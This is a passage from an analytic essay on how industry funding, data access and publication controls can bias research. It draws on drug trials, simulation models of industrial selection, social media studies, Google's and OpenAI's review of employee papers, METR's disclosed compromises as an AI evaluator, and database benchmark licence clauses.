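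Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar problem in research on Facebook, where studies of possible harms used a stricter statistical test than studies of benefits. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Meta's researchers used this threshold when they reported that Facebook increased voter turnout, and a looser 10% threshold in a study of its benefits for well-being. Later studies of possible harms around the 2020 US election, which Meta ran with outside academics, applied a stricter test that corrects for asking many questions at once. In one of them, leaving Facebook was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The probability of a result at least that large by chance was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the researchers didn't count the result as significant.

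The correction is good practice, and an academic might have insisted on it without prompting from Meta. But readers who compare the benefits with the harms are comparing results that had to pass different tests. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer reject the charge that recent studies gave industry partners control over how researchers coded variables, though they agree that companies have too much power over access to data.

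A company can also publish selectively. The 2003 review found that research funded by drug companies was less likely to be published than other research. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell substantially after the platform intervened during the protests of 2020. Hate speech was falling on all platforms by then. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook study of an intervention that failed. They suspect that Facebook had tried other interventions, but outsiders cannot check.

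Sponsorship may also affect how conclusions are worded. The 0.83 in the Cochrane table means that sponsored studies were about a sixth less likely than others to draw conclusions that matched their results. Sponsors are often well placed to influence the wording. Of the 95 articles in the statin sample that declared industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role, and 19 of those reported that the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped to write the paper. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials in *The Lancet* and found only one in which academic authors had entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor.

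Publishing a study's plan in advance should limit some of these choices, but perhaps not enough, because a sponsor can write its preferred comparison into the plan and then follow it. Among the 409 industry-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 90% of those with a full public protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

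### Choosing whom to fund

A sponsor can leave all those decisions to the researchers and still change what a field believes. Holman and Bruner (2017) call this industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, using a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats as their example.

Irregular heartbeats often precede heart attacks, and in the 1970s some cardiologists hoped that suppressing them with drugs would prevent deaths. Bernard Lown of Harvard warned that the drugs might be dangerous, and his colleagues tested them by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were more enthusiastic and tested whether the drugs made heartbeats regular, which takes days or weeks rather than the years needed to count deaths. Drug companies funded the faster method. When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, companies cancelled his contracts.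 Morganroth kept his funding and the views he had held before he received it. He published prolifically and chaired a conference that manufacturers convened on how regulators should evaluate the drugs.

When a large trial eventually measured deaths, 8.3% of patients on two of the drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 3.5% on a placebo, according to Wiki Journal Club. By then doctors had prescribed such drugs widely, and one estimate puts the resulting deaths in the tens of thousands or more.

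The money may have unconsciously swayed these researchers. To exclude that influence, Holman and Bruner built a computer model of 20 researchers whom money can't sway. Each researcher repeatedly chooses between a drug, which truly succeeds 45% of the time, and no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. They test whichever option they currently believe is better, then revise their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with.

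In the model, researchers use different methods, so the same drug appears more effective in some researchers' trials than in others. Each researcher has a personal success rate for each option, drawn from a bell curve around the true rate. A wider curve means a more diverse field. Researchers also differ in output, starting at between 50 and 100 trials a round. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies an existing researcher's method. The chance of copying a given researcher equals that researcher's share of all trials, on the assumption that productive scientists train more students.

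The sponsor's only rule is to fund researcher *i* if *pᵢ* > *p* + *T*, where *pᵢ* is how often the drug succeeds under that researcher's method, *p* is its true success rate and *T* is a margin the sponsor chooses. If the true success rate is 45% and the margin is 3 percentage points, the sponsor funds anyone whose method makes the drug appear to work more than 48% of the time. The money buys extra trials and has no effect on anyone's beliefs or methods.

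Even so, the simulated field settled on the better option less often when the sponsor was involved, and less often still as funding rose. The extra trials persuaded colleagues and brought the funded researchers more students. When all the researchers used the same method, the sponsor had nobody to favour and the effect disappeared.

Public money can worsen industry's influence on research. Holman and Bruner added to their model an independent agency that funded the most productive researchers, and it gave disproportionately to those whom industry had already made productive. The field improved when the agency ignored industry-funded trials. A foundation that supports the AI evaluators with the longest publication lists could make the same mistake if free computing power and early access from labs helped those evaluators publish more.

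The model gives its sponsor an unrealistic advantage, because the sponsor knows from the start which methods will favour the drug. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) removes that advantage. Its sponsor has to learn which of 100 scientists produce welcome results by funding them and seeing what they find. The sponsor still pulled the field away from the truth, and in very diverse fields it could lead scientists to agree on the wrong answer. The researchers also doubt that an agency could ignore industry-funded work in practice, because disclosure is so poor. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random largely counteracted the sponsor's influence. But that funder could support as many scientists as it liked, so the result doesn't show that a small random-funding scheme would help against a much richer company.

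Both models show that selection can mislead an honest field, but they do not show how often it does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty groups test AI models for a certain defect. Ten use a method that finds it 80% of the time, and ten use one that finds it 40% of the time, so the average detection rate is 60%. Labs then give more money and access to the groups with the weaker method, perhaps because it is quicker. Some of the other groups close or switch, until four groups use the stronger method and sixteen use the weaker one. The average falls to 48%, although neither method has changed and no group has hidden anything.

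How much this matters depends on how many groups examine each model. If all twenty groups tested the same model independently and published their results, at least one would almost certainly find the defect under either mix. If a lab admits two groups picked at random, the chance that at least one finds it falls from about 84% to 73%. A lab that chooses the two itself can pick both from the sixteen, which lowers the chance to 64%.

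### AI and technology research

Nobody has yet compared sponsored and independent AI evaluations as Cochrane did for drug trials. The closest evidence concerns the topics researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those from six US universities, all published between January 2020 and March 2025. About 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones had titles or abstracts containing words linked to risks that appear once people use a product, such as medical errors, misinformation and addictive behaviour.

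Strauss and colleagues describe this as severe neglect by the companies, but 6% is low too. The gap comes mainly from medicine and misinformation, which each appear in about 1.5% of academic papers and 0.5% to 0.6% of corporate ones. Companies gave more attention to accuracy, which includes models' invented facts and coding errors, with about 1.6% of their papers compared with 0.8% of academic ones. They also devoted a larger share of their research to safety and reliability overall, 16% compared with 12%. They mostly left work on ethics and bias to universities.

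Commercial incentives alone don't explain these differences. Strauss and colleagues also attribute them to a long-standing concern with catastrophic risk, which directs attention to the model and away from how people use it. The comparison is also between companies' employees and academics, rather than between outsiders with and without lab funding. Many academics have industry ties too. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for a big technology company or received funding from one.

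Research on social media bears more directly on the question of outside funding. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They found that 49% of the articles had an author who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received their funding or collaborated with their staff within the period for which the journal requires disclosure. Only 20% of the articles disclosed any such tie. The gap of 29 percentage points is the "nearly one-third" in the headline of Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). Bak-Coleman wants journals to audit the social media research they have published and correct any article that broke their rules.

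Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had an industry tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of funding and collaboration. Authors who had written six or more of these articles almost always had a tie. This pattern is roughly what industrial selection would produce, but it could also arise if companies seek out scientists who are already prominent.

Topics also differed. Articles with industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, which tends to draw attention to users' choices. They were unusually rare in research on how platforms work, which tends to draw attention to the product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether companies changed what scientists studied or chose scientists who already studied those topics. They compared only topics, so their work isn't evidence that scientists with ties reached conclusions more favorable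 to the companies.

The team defines a tie broadly. One author with a tie is enough for an article to count, and Microsoft funding counts even if the article is about Twitter. But public records miss many ties. When the team checked the CVs of academics who had edited these articles, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them appeared in public sources. The team also disclosed its own ties, including a research centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

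### What carries over from medicine

The ways a sponsor can influence a medical study carry over most easily to AI. An AI evaluator has to choose which dangers to test for, how hard to push the model, what counts as a failure and how to word the summary. AI has fewer settled conventions for these choices than medicine, so a sponsor's preferences can influence them more.

The size of the effect in medicine doesn't carry over to AI safety research. The Cochrane figure of 1.27 is about whether a product works, whereas a safety evaluation tests whether it does harm. On harms, the review had only four papers, and its estimate is compatible with sponsored studies being much more favourable than other studies or somewhat less favourable. The medical evidence is therefore weakest where it most resembles AI safety testing. Tobacco research is a closer match because it also concerned harm, but tobacco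 companies were defending a product whose harm threatened their whole business. AI labs have some reason to want evaluators to find flaws, because they can often fix them before the model goes on sale.

It is also less obvious which result an AI lab wants, whereas a drug company wants its drug to work. A lab would like to hear that its safeguards hold, but it can also benefit from a finding that its model has dangerous abilities, because the finding advertises how capable the model is. Hiscott suggests, more cynically, that AI companies may stress the risks so that regulators will turn to them for guidance. Anyone counting "favourable" AI evaluations would first have to define favourable for each test.

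Medical researchers sort studies by who funded them. That method would classify METR's work as independent, even though METR depends on labs for access. Comparing published results also misses any findings that researchers chose to withhold.

AI has an advantage over medicine because its tests are often easier to repeat. A drug trial takes years and thousands of patients, but anyone with a modest budget can rerun many tests on a released model within days. If a lab's chosen evaluator used a weak method, a competitor or a graduate student can show it, as long as the evaluator has described the test in enough detail and the lab still offers the same version of the model.

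## Do funded or dependent researchers hold back criticism?

Evidence about criticism that researchers withhold has to come from contracts, surveys, interviews and occasional public admissions. Most of it concerns medicine and public health, where some researchers clearly do hold back. Nobody has measured how often AI evaluators hold back criticism.

### Why silence is hard to measure

When a report leaves out a criticism, only a few people know why, and readers cannot tell from the published text. If a nonprofit cuts a paragraph criticising a lab's monitoring, the director may have feared losing access, the lab may have asked for the cut on security grounds, or a colleague may have found an error. According to METR's description of its confidentiality rules, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it by codename. The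 rules protect labs' secrets, but they also mean that outsiders have to take METR's word for what it leaves out.

People who censor themselves may also hide the evidence that they did so. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, ran into this problem when she studied scientists whose grants politicians had attacked. Many had removed controversial words from their later applications, so a keyword search of the public grants database could no longer show whether funding for those topics had fallen. She also points out that all scientists adapt their plans to what funders want. A researcher who drops an unfundable question may see this as simply being realistic.

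AI researchers may also keep quiet because they fear their colleagues, perhaps more than they fear losing a lab's funding or access. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys in which 9% to 25% of academics, and 43% of PhD students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
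| Contracts | What power a sponsor has over publication | Whether the sponsor used it, or researchers wrote with it in mind |
| Surveys | How many researchers report pressure or self-censorship | People who don't reply, and often studies that never appeared |
| Interviews | How and why researchers changed their work | How common the behaviour is |
| First-person disclosures | What a named person or organisation admits to | Whatever they chose not to admit |

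### Publication rights in drug trials

Contracts are the easiest of these to study, because they set out a sponsor's powers in writing. *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined the protocols, or detailed plans, of 44 company-initiated trials from 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 had other constraints. In 16 trials the sponsor could look at the data as they came in, and in 16 more it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. None of the published trial reports mentioned any of this. The study also found similar constraints in 44 protocols from 2004.

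Gøtzsche later helped repeat the exercise with 42 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) found explicit constraints in 29 of the 32 trials whose main sponsor was a company, but in only one of the ten to which a company had only contributed. Across all 42 trials, the sponsor could delay publication in 21, and the investigators had to comply with its comments in 13. The team had to sign confidentiality agreements to read the trial documents, so it couldn't publish detailed examples.

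Some counts combine a sponsor's right to read a manuscript with the much stronger right to block it. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* reports that 86% of protocols with a publication agreement let a company reject the manuscript "or at least review" it. It also cites a 2004 survey of 107 US medical schools, in which about 85% said they would refuse a contract that let the sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. Both figures could be right if most universities let sponsors review manuscripts but not block them.

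These studies show what powers sponsors had, but rarely whether they used them. A company might hold a veto for years without using it, either because it respects its researchers' judgement or because they never send it anything it would want to block.

### Surveys of pressure from funders

In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) asked researchers from 208 published trials of programmes to change health behaviour, such as smoking or diet, about pressure from funders. The survey covered seven things a funder might have done, including requesting different conclusions, delaying publication until a better moment and trying to discredit the research team.

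Researchers from 104 trials replied. Of the 98 who answered these questions, 18 (18%) reported at least one such event. The most common, reported by 9%, was that the funder had been reluctant to publish because it considered the results unfavourable.

With half the authors missing, the true rate could be very different. It would be 9% (18 of 208) if none of the missing authors had experienced suppression, and 59% (122 of 208) if all of them had. McCrabb and colleagues believe 18% is an underestimate. They found authors through published trials, so they missed any trial that a funder had suppressed completely, and some authors may have been afraid to answer honestly. But authors with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, which would push the figure up.

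No author with purely industry or charitable funding reported suppression. Half of the 18 had money from government bodies other than research agencies, such as health departments. McCrabb and colleagues were mainly interested in government funding, and their groups were too small to compare funders reliably, so companies may not behave any better. The result does show that funders with no product to sell can also dislike a finding. A health department may not want to hear that its programme failed, and a government that has promoted AI might react the same way to an evaluator it funds.

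An earlier survey of Australian ecologists and conservation scientists, which McCrabb and colleagues cite, did find suppression in industry. About 30% of industry scientists and 34% of government scientists reported it, compared with 5% of university scientists. Most of it affected internal communication and contact with the media.

McCrabb's questions cover only what funders did, so a researcher who left out a result because they guessed the funder would object would have had nothing to report.

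### Self-censorship after a political attack

Kempner studied this kind of anticipation. In 2003 Republican members of the US Congress criticised several grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, most of them for research on sexual behaviour. A congressional staff member then mistakenly sent the NIH a much longer list of more than 250 grants. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed the grants, defended all of them and withdrew no money.

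Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers involved and then sent a survey to all 162, of whom 82 (51%) replied. Half of the respondents said they now removed "red flag" words, such as "gay" and "needle-exchange", from the titles and summaries of their applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Some NIH staff had recommended such changes.

About 24% changed more than their wording. About 17% dropped studies or didn't renew them, and 7% reframed their research to make it less sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences. Four people changed jobs or left the country because of the controversy, and one of them gave up academic research.

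Fifty-five percent of the respondents thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only 34% thought their own chances had fallen. Kempner attributes the difference to respondents expecting self-censorship to protect them. All but eight had already applied to the NIH again, and researchers said in interviews that only federal grants could pay for projects on the scale they wanted. AI evaluators who need unreleased models have even less choice, because each model is available from only one lab.

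The survey has clear weaknesses. Kempner asked people to recall decisions from two or three years earlier and had no comparison group, and she says she can't show that the controversy caused the changes. Three people refused to take part because they feared the data might be subpoenaed, while eight were openly enthusiastic, so the sample may underrepresent the most frightened researchers and overrepresent the most defiant. About 10% said they had felt proud to be on the list, though Kempner found that defiant researchers censored themselves too.

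AI labs seldom attack evaluators by name in public, so Kempner's percentages don't apply here. Her more useful finding is that researchers changed their work even though their funder had supported them and nobody had lost a grant.

### An illustrative model of withholding

A simple model shows how a small fear could have this effect. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Let *v* be the value that an evaluator places on publishing a criticism, and *V* the value it places on future access to the lab's models. Let *p* be the chance, as the evaluator fears it, that publishing will cost it that access. The expected cost of publishing is *p* times *V*, so the evaluator withholds the criticism if

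*v* < *pV*

If *p* is 3% and *V* is 50, the expected loss is 1.5, so the evaluator withholds a finding worth 1 but publishes one worth 10. The lab has made no threats and may never have considered cutting off access.

Small omissions can add up. If an evaluator has ten findings worth 1 each and would report each one separately, it withholds all ten, which loses as much value as withholding the finding worth 10. If it put all ten in a single report and still estimated the risk at 3%, it would publish them.

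The evaluator could also soften a finding. Suppose milder wording conveys half of the value but lowers the perceived chance of losing access to 0.5%. For a finding worth 2, publishing in plain words yields 0.5 after subtracting the expected loss (2 − 1.5), while the milder version yields 0.75 (1 − 0.25). The evaluator therefore chooses the milder version, although it would have published in plain words if the only alternative were silence. With these numbers, it softens every finding worth between 0.5 and 2.5.

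In the model, the evaluator publishes serious findings only because *p* stays at 3%. A lab might well react more strongly to a more damaging report. If the evaluator feared a 30% chance of losing access over the finding worth 10, the expected loss would be 15 and it would withhold that finding too. A guarantee of continued access would lower *p*, and another source of the same evidence would lower *V*. A reputation for candour could also encourage an evaluator to publish, since donors and readers may value it more after it has criticised a lab.

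Withholding a trivial criticism can sometimes serve the public, if it preserves access that would let the evaluator discover something dangerous. But *V* may also include the staff's salaries and prestige, and the evaluator estimates every quantity itself. Readers who don't know that criticism was withheld may take its absence as a good sign.

### METR's account of its own restraint

Brundage and colleagues warned in January 2026 that evaluators who need access to future models "may face implicit pressure" to avoid findings that could jeopardise that access. A few months later, METR wrote that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies had influenced the design of the project behind its Frontier Risk Report, as well as smaller decisions along the way. The report assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using models and information that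 the companies had shared.

One result was that a company could withdraw for any reason, without METR telling readers, until it had approved the release of its non-public information. METR refuses payment from AI companies, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that a company that merely opts in to an evaluation also controls its terms.

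Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR set what it called a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR responded with minor edits that corrected details or added information.

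METR also tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety", and it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were hard to defend and had little bearing on its main assessment.

These omissions look like the findings worth 1 in the model, since an irrelevant claim has little value. A careful author would cut a weak and irrelevant claim about anybody, so the cuts made the report kinder to the companies only if METR was less strict with weak claims that flattered them. METR mentions cutting only unflattering claims, and it does so in a passage about the importance of good relations with companies, so a reader has some reason to suspect that it was less strict with flattering ones.

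The missing comparisons are harder to dismiss, since a regulator or customer would want to know which company was doing worst. METR may still have been right to leave them out, because a ranking would have given the lowest-ranked company a reason to exit silently and could have misled readers if the companies had shared different amounts of information.

METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this, and calls the project an excellent step towards a repeatable form of outside assessment. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see. Its confidence is plausible, because a report can lose many small criticisms and still be right about the main risk, but outsiders can't check this. METR wrote a private report for each company before the public one, so an independent reader with both could count the criticisms that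 were dropped, though not those METR never wrote down.

METR deserves credit for the disclosure. An evaluator that had made the same compromises and kept quiet about them would have looked more independent.

### Google's review of sensitive papers

Employees depend on a lab more than outside evaluators do, because it pays their salaries and decides what they may publish under its name. Leaked documents about how companies review employees' papers give a rare chance to compare a draft with the published version.

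In 2020 Google added a review of "sensitive topics" to its usual checks on employees' research. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report, says researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, including China, the oil industry and bias in Google's services. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

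One of these papers was about software that recommends videos and other content. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version says instead that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed every reference to Google products, including YouTube.

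Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data. In February 2021 one of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, emailed hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by Google's lawyers. According to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), he wrote that the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had required the authors to delete their finding about copyrighted content. Google denied trying to control the paper's tone. It said the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately and that a thorough edit had followed. That could explain cuts to the passages on copyright, but it doesn't explain the change from "concerns" to "considerations" very well.

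The best-known dispute is less clear. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper with five others on the risks of large language models, such as their energy use and the racist language in their training data. She left Google in December 2020 after refusing to retract it. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had given reviewers only a day.

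MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gives some reasons to doubt this explanation. The draft had 128 references and mentioned some of the work Dean said was missing. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. But Reuters couldn't establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics process. Google tried to stop a critical paper from appearing under its name, but its motive is disputed.

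The paper appeared anyway, perhaps partly because Google didn't employ all of its authors. Emily Bender, a tenured professor at the University of Washington, gave the magazine a draft but asked it not to name her co-authors at Google, for fear of repercussions. She worried that Google's actions could have "a chilling effect" on later research. A version that went online in January 2021 listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among the authors, without a Google affiliation. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Gebru's team, said through a lawyer that Google had ordered her name removed.

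Google promised to change its sensitive topics review. Dean told staff in February 2021 that the process "is and was confusing", and BusinessLIVE reports that a new questionnaire was meant to spare most papers extra vetting. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times four years later that the company had made its vetting stricter and publication harder.

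### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, a researcher on its economics team, had left in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises accounts from *WIRED*'s sources, who said his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team left. Cunningham now works at METR.

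Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company should talk about hard subjects. But he added that OpenAI releases AI as well as studying it, so people expect it "to take agency for the outcomes". That could mean solving the problems that research uncovers, or it could be a reason to publish less about them. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said it had expanded its economics work since hiring Aaron Chatterji as chief economist.

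This evidence is weaker than the evidence about Google. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies a specific finding that OpenAI withheld or a sentence it changed. Gizmodo reports that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is known for political damage control. This reporting line gives the research team a conflict of interest even if Lehane has never interfered with a paper.

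Miles Brundage, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in October 2024. He wrote publicly that the company was so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". By this account, a company's caution can hold back research even if nobody is trying to hide a bad result.

In April 2026, OpenAI published a study in which its economists classed 18% of US jobs as at relatively higher risk of near-term elimination. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* presents the study as a reply to gloomier forecasts. The study therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would have released a much bleaker estimate.

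Outside economists can now work under a similar arrangement. OpenAI (2026) invited proposals in June for its Economic Research Exchange, which offers each project a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for research assistance, and access to data about how people use its products. Researchers design and analyze their studies independently, but they must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path". The review is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance, and "appropriate context".

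Privacy is a good reason for review, because the data describe real users. But "appropriate context" is vague enough to cover the changes in tone that Google's reviewers wanted. The published terms don't mention a veto, but they are preliminary, so the signed contracts could be looser or stricter. OpenAI's rules for another programme are more encouraging. The selection criteria in *Teen development research grants* include a project's ability to produce trustworthy findings, whether or not they favour AI companies.

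### Evaluators that published criticism anyway

Dependence doesn't always silence an evaluator. In March 2026 METR published the flaws its staff member found in Anthropic's agent monitoring, although it had needed Anthropic's permission to look for them. It evidently didn't lose access because of that report, since it was still reviewing Anthropic's safety claims in October, when it published a sharply critical assessment of the company's evidence. An evaluator that saw this should lower its estimate of *p*, at least for Anthropic.

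These examples come from one evaluator and one lab. METR takes no fees from labs, so they are weak evidence of how a firm that needs the next contract to pay its staff would behave. An Anthropic employee had also proposed the search for vulnerabilities, so the company presumably wanted to hear about any that were found. The October review is a better test because it challenged one of Anthropic's public claims, which the company had an interest in defending. Both findings were important enough that an evaluator using the model would probably have published them, so smaller findings may still have been held back.

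Google's researchers also published a critical result. After more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers, their paper on training data still reported that language models can leak personal information. The edits Carlini complained about mostly changed the paper's wording and its treatment of copyright. Among the researchers Kempner studied, changes of wording were also about twice as common as dropped or reframed studies.

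## What happens when a company can withdraw data or access?

The researchers Kempner studied changed their work even though nobody had taken away their grants. Some companies do cut researchers off, and others use contracts to stop them from publishing. The longest records of these practices come from database software and social media, where outsiders have needed companies' permission for years.

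### The DeWitt clause

In the early 1980s David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, developed a standard set of database speed tests with two colleagues. They ran the tests on several products and published the results, naming each product. Oracle's database was very slow. DeWitt recalled that Oracle's chief, Larry Ellison, called the head of DeWitt's department and said, "You have to fire this guy" (Dyck, *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, 2002).

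The university kept DeWitt. According to *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (Olsson and Xin, 2021), Oracle added a licence term forbidding anyone to publish benchmark results for its databases, and most other vendors copied it. Programmers call this term a DeWitt clause. A typical version allows publication only with the vendor's written consent. Oracle (2025) still includes one in a licence for software that customers run on their own machines.

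The clause lets a vendor control the published evidence without disputing any results. If the vendor approves only flattering tests, buyers will see only good results, even if every tester was honest and competent. Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by disguising a product as "DBMS-X" (a DBMS is a database management system). Readers then learn that a commercial database is slow, but not which one.

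DeWitt thought his tests were useful because they named vendors. *The Wisconsin Benchmark* describes how vendors competed to publish better numbers and had to fix their products' weaknesses, until the large differences between products in 1983 had mostly disappeared. DeWitt also writes that a chief executive, whom he doesn't name, repeatedly complained to his department. DeWitt kept his job but became more cautious. When he and his colleagues developed tests for databases with many simultaneous users, they deliberately avoided comparing vendors. The new tests attracted little interest, and DeWitt later called "being gun shy" a mistake.

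Vendors can have fair complaints about outside tests. DeWitt's original benchmark tested only one user at a time, so it didn't cover features that a busy company would need. A tester might also use an old version or the wrong settings. These are good reasons for a vendor to ask for a correction or publish a reply, but a veto also lets the vendor block accurate results.

A New York court considered one such veto in 2003. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, had printed a notice on its disks that banned customers from publishing benchmark results or reviews without its consent. In 1999 the company refused an online magazine's request to review its firewall. The magazine published an unfavourable review anyway, and the company protested, quoting the notice. According to the judgment in *People v. Network Associates, Inc*, published on FindLaw, the company told investigators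 that it had never enforced the ban or withheld consent.

The court barred the company from using the notice because its reference to "rules and regulations" could make customers think it had the force of law. The judge didn't decide that every DeWitt clause is unlawful, and a clearly worded one in the licence itself might be lawful. The judge also rejected the argument that the notice was harmless because nobody had shown that it deterred a reviewer. Under New York law, it was enough that the wording could deceive people.

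Some vendors have since dropped their clauses. Databricks, where Olsson and Xin worked, removed its own in 2021. Under its new terms, if a competitor tests Databricks' product, Databricks may test the competitor's and publish the results, even if the competitor's licence forbids it. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses have similar terms. Databricks had just set an official speed record, so it expected to do well in open comparisons. A company with a slow product would have less reason to drop its clause. Independent academics gain nothing from a reciprocal clause because they have no product to test.

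### Social Science One

Social media companies have a simpler form of control because they hold the data. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of Facebook users' data, Facebook agreed to share data with academics through a new body, Social Science One. More than a year and a half later, the academics in charge complained in their *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* that Facebook had repeatedly delayed the work and had supplied only a "light" dataset of little scientific value.

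Facebook eventually provided a much larger dataset. Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, who led Social Science One, announced that the dataset contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links that people had shared on Facebook. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the US data was wrong. It had left out users with no detectable political leanings, about half of Facebook's US users.

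Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, had noticed the problem when he compared the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts. Some academics had by then worked with the faulty data for about two years, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Facebook called the flaw a technical error and said it had told the affected researchers itself.

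The error doesn't seem to have been an attempt to improve Facebook's image, because it made the company look worse. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis of fake news with the corrected data, and fake news sites' share of clicks on links fell from 10% to 7%. Both figures were well above the 2.5% in a representative sample of internet users, because the dataset covered only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, and fake news is more likely than other content to reach that threshold.

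Researchers who receive data from a company can reach wrong conclusions even if the company doesn't intend to mislead them. Giglietto noticed the missing half only because he had other figures to compare with the data. An AI evaluator that receives a lab's summary of its own monitoring logs may have nothing to compare it with.

### The NYU Ad Observatory

Researchers at New York University tried to avoid depending on Facebook for data by collecting it themselves. Their project, the Ad Observatory, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political adverts they saw on Facebook and Facebook's explanations for showing them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and the project's access to its platform.

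Facebook said it was protecting its users. *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021) says the extension collected usernames and links to profiles, including information about people who had never installed it. Facebook had warned the researchers before they launched the extension in 2020, and that October it gave them 45 days to stop. It had also offered them its own data on how election adverts were targeted, which it described as more comprehensive, but they declined.

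Clark also mentioned Facebook's privacy obligations under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had fined the company $5 billion over privacy. Within days, an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to object that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research" (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). Facebook had by then conceded that the researchers had broken its own privacy terms, which it wrote in response to the order, and not the order itself (ITPro, *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*).

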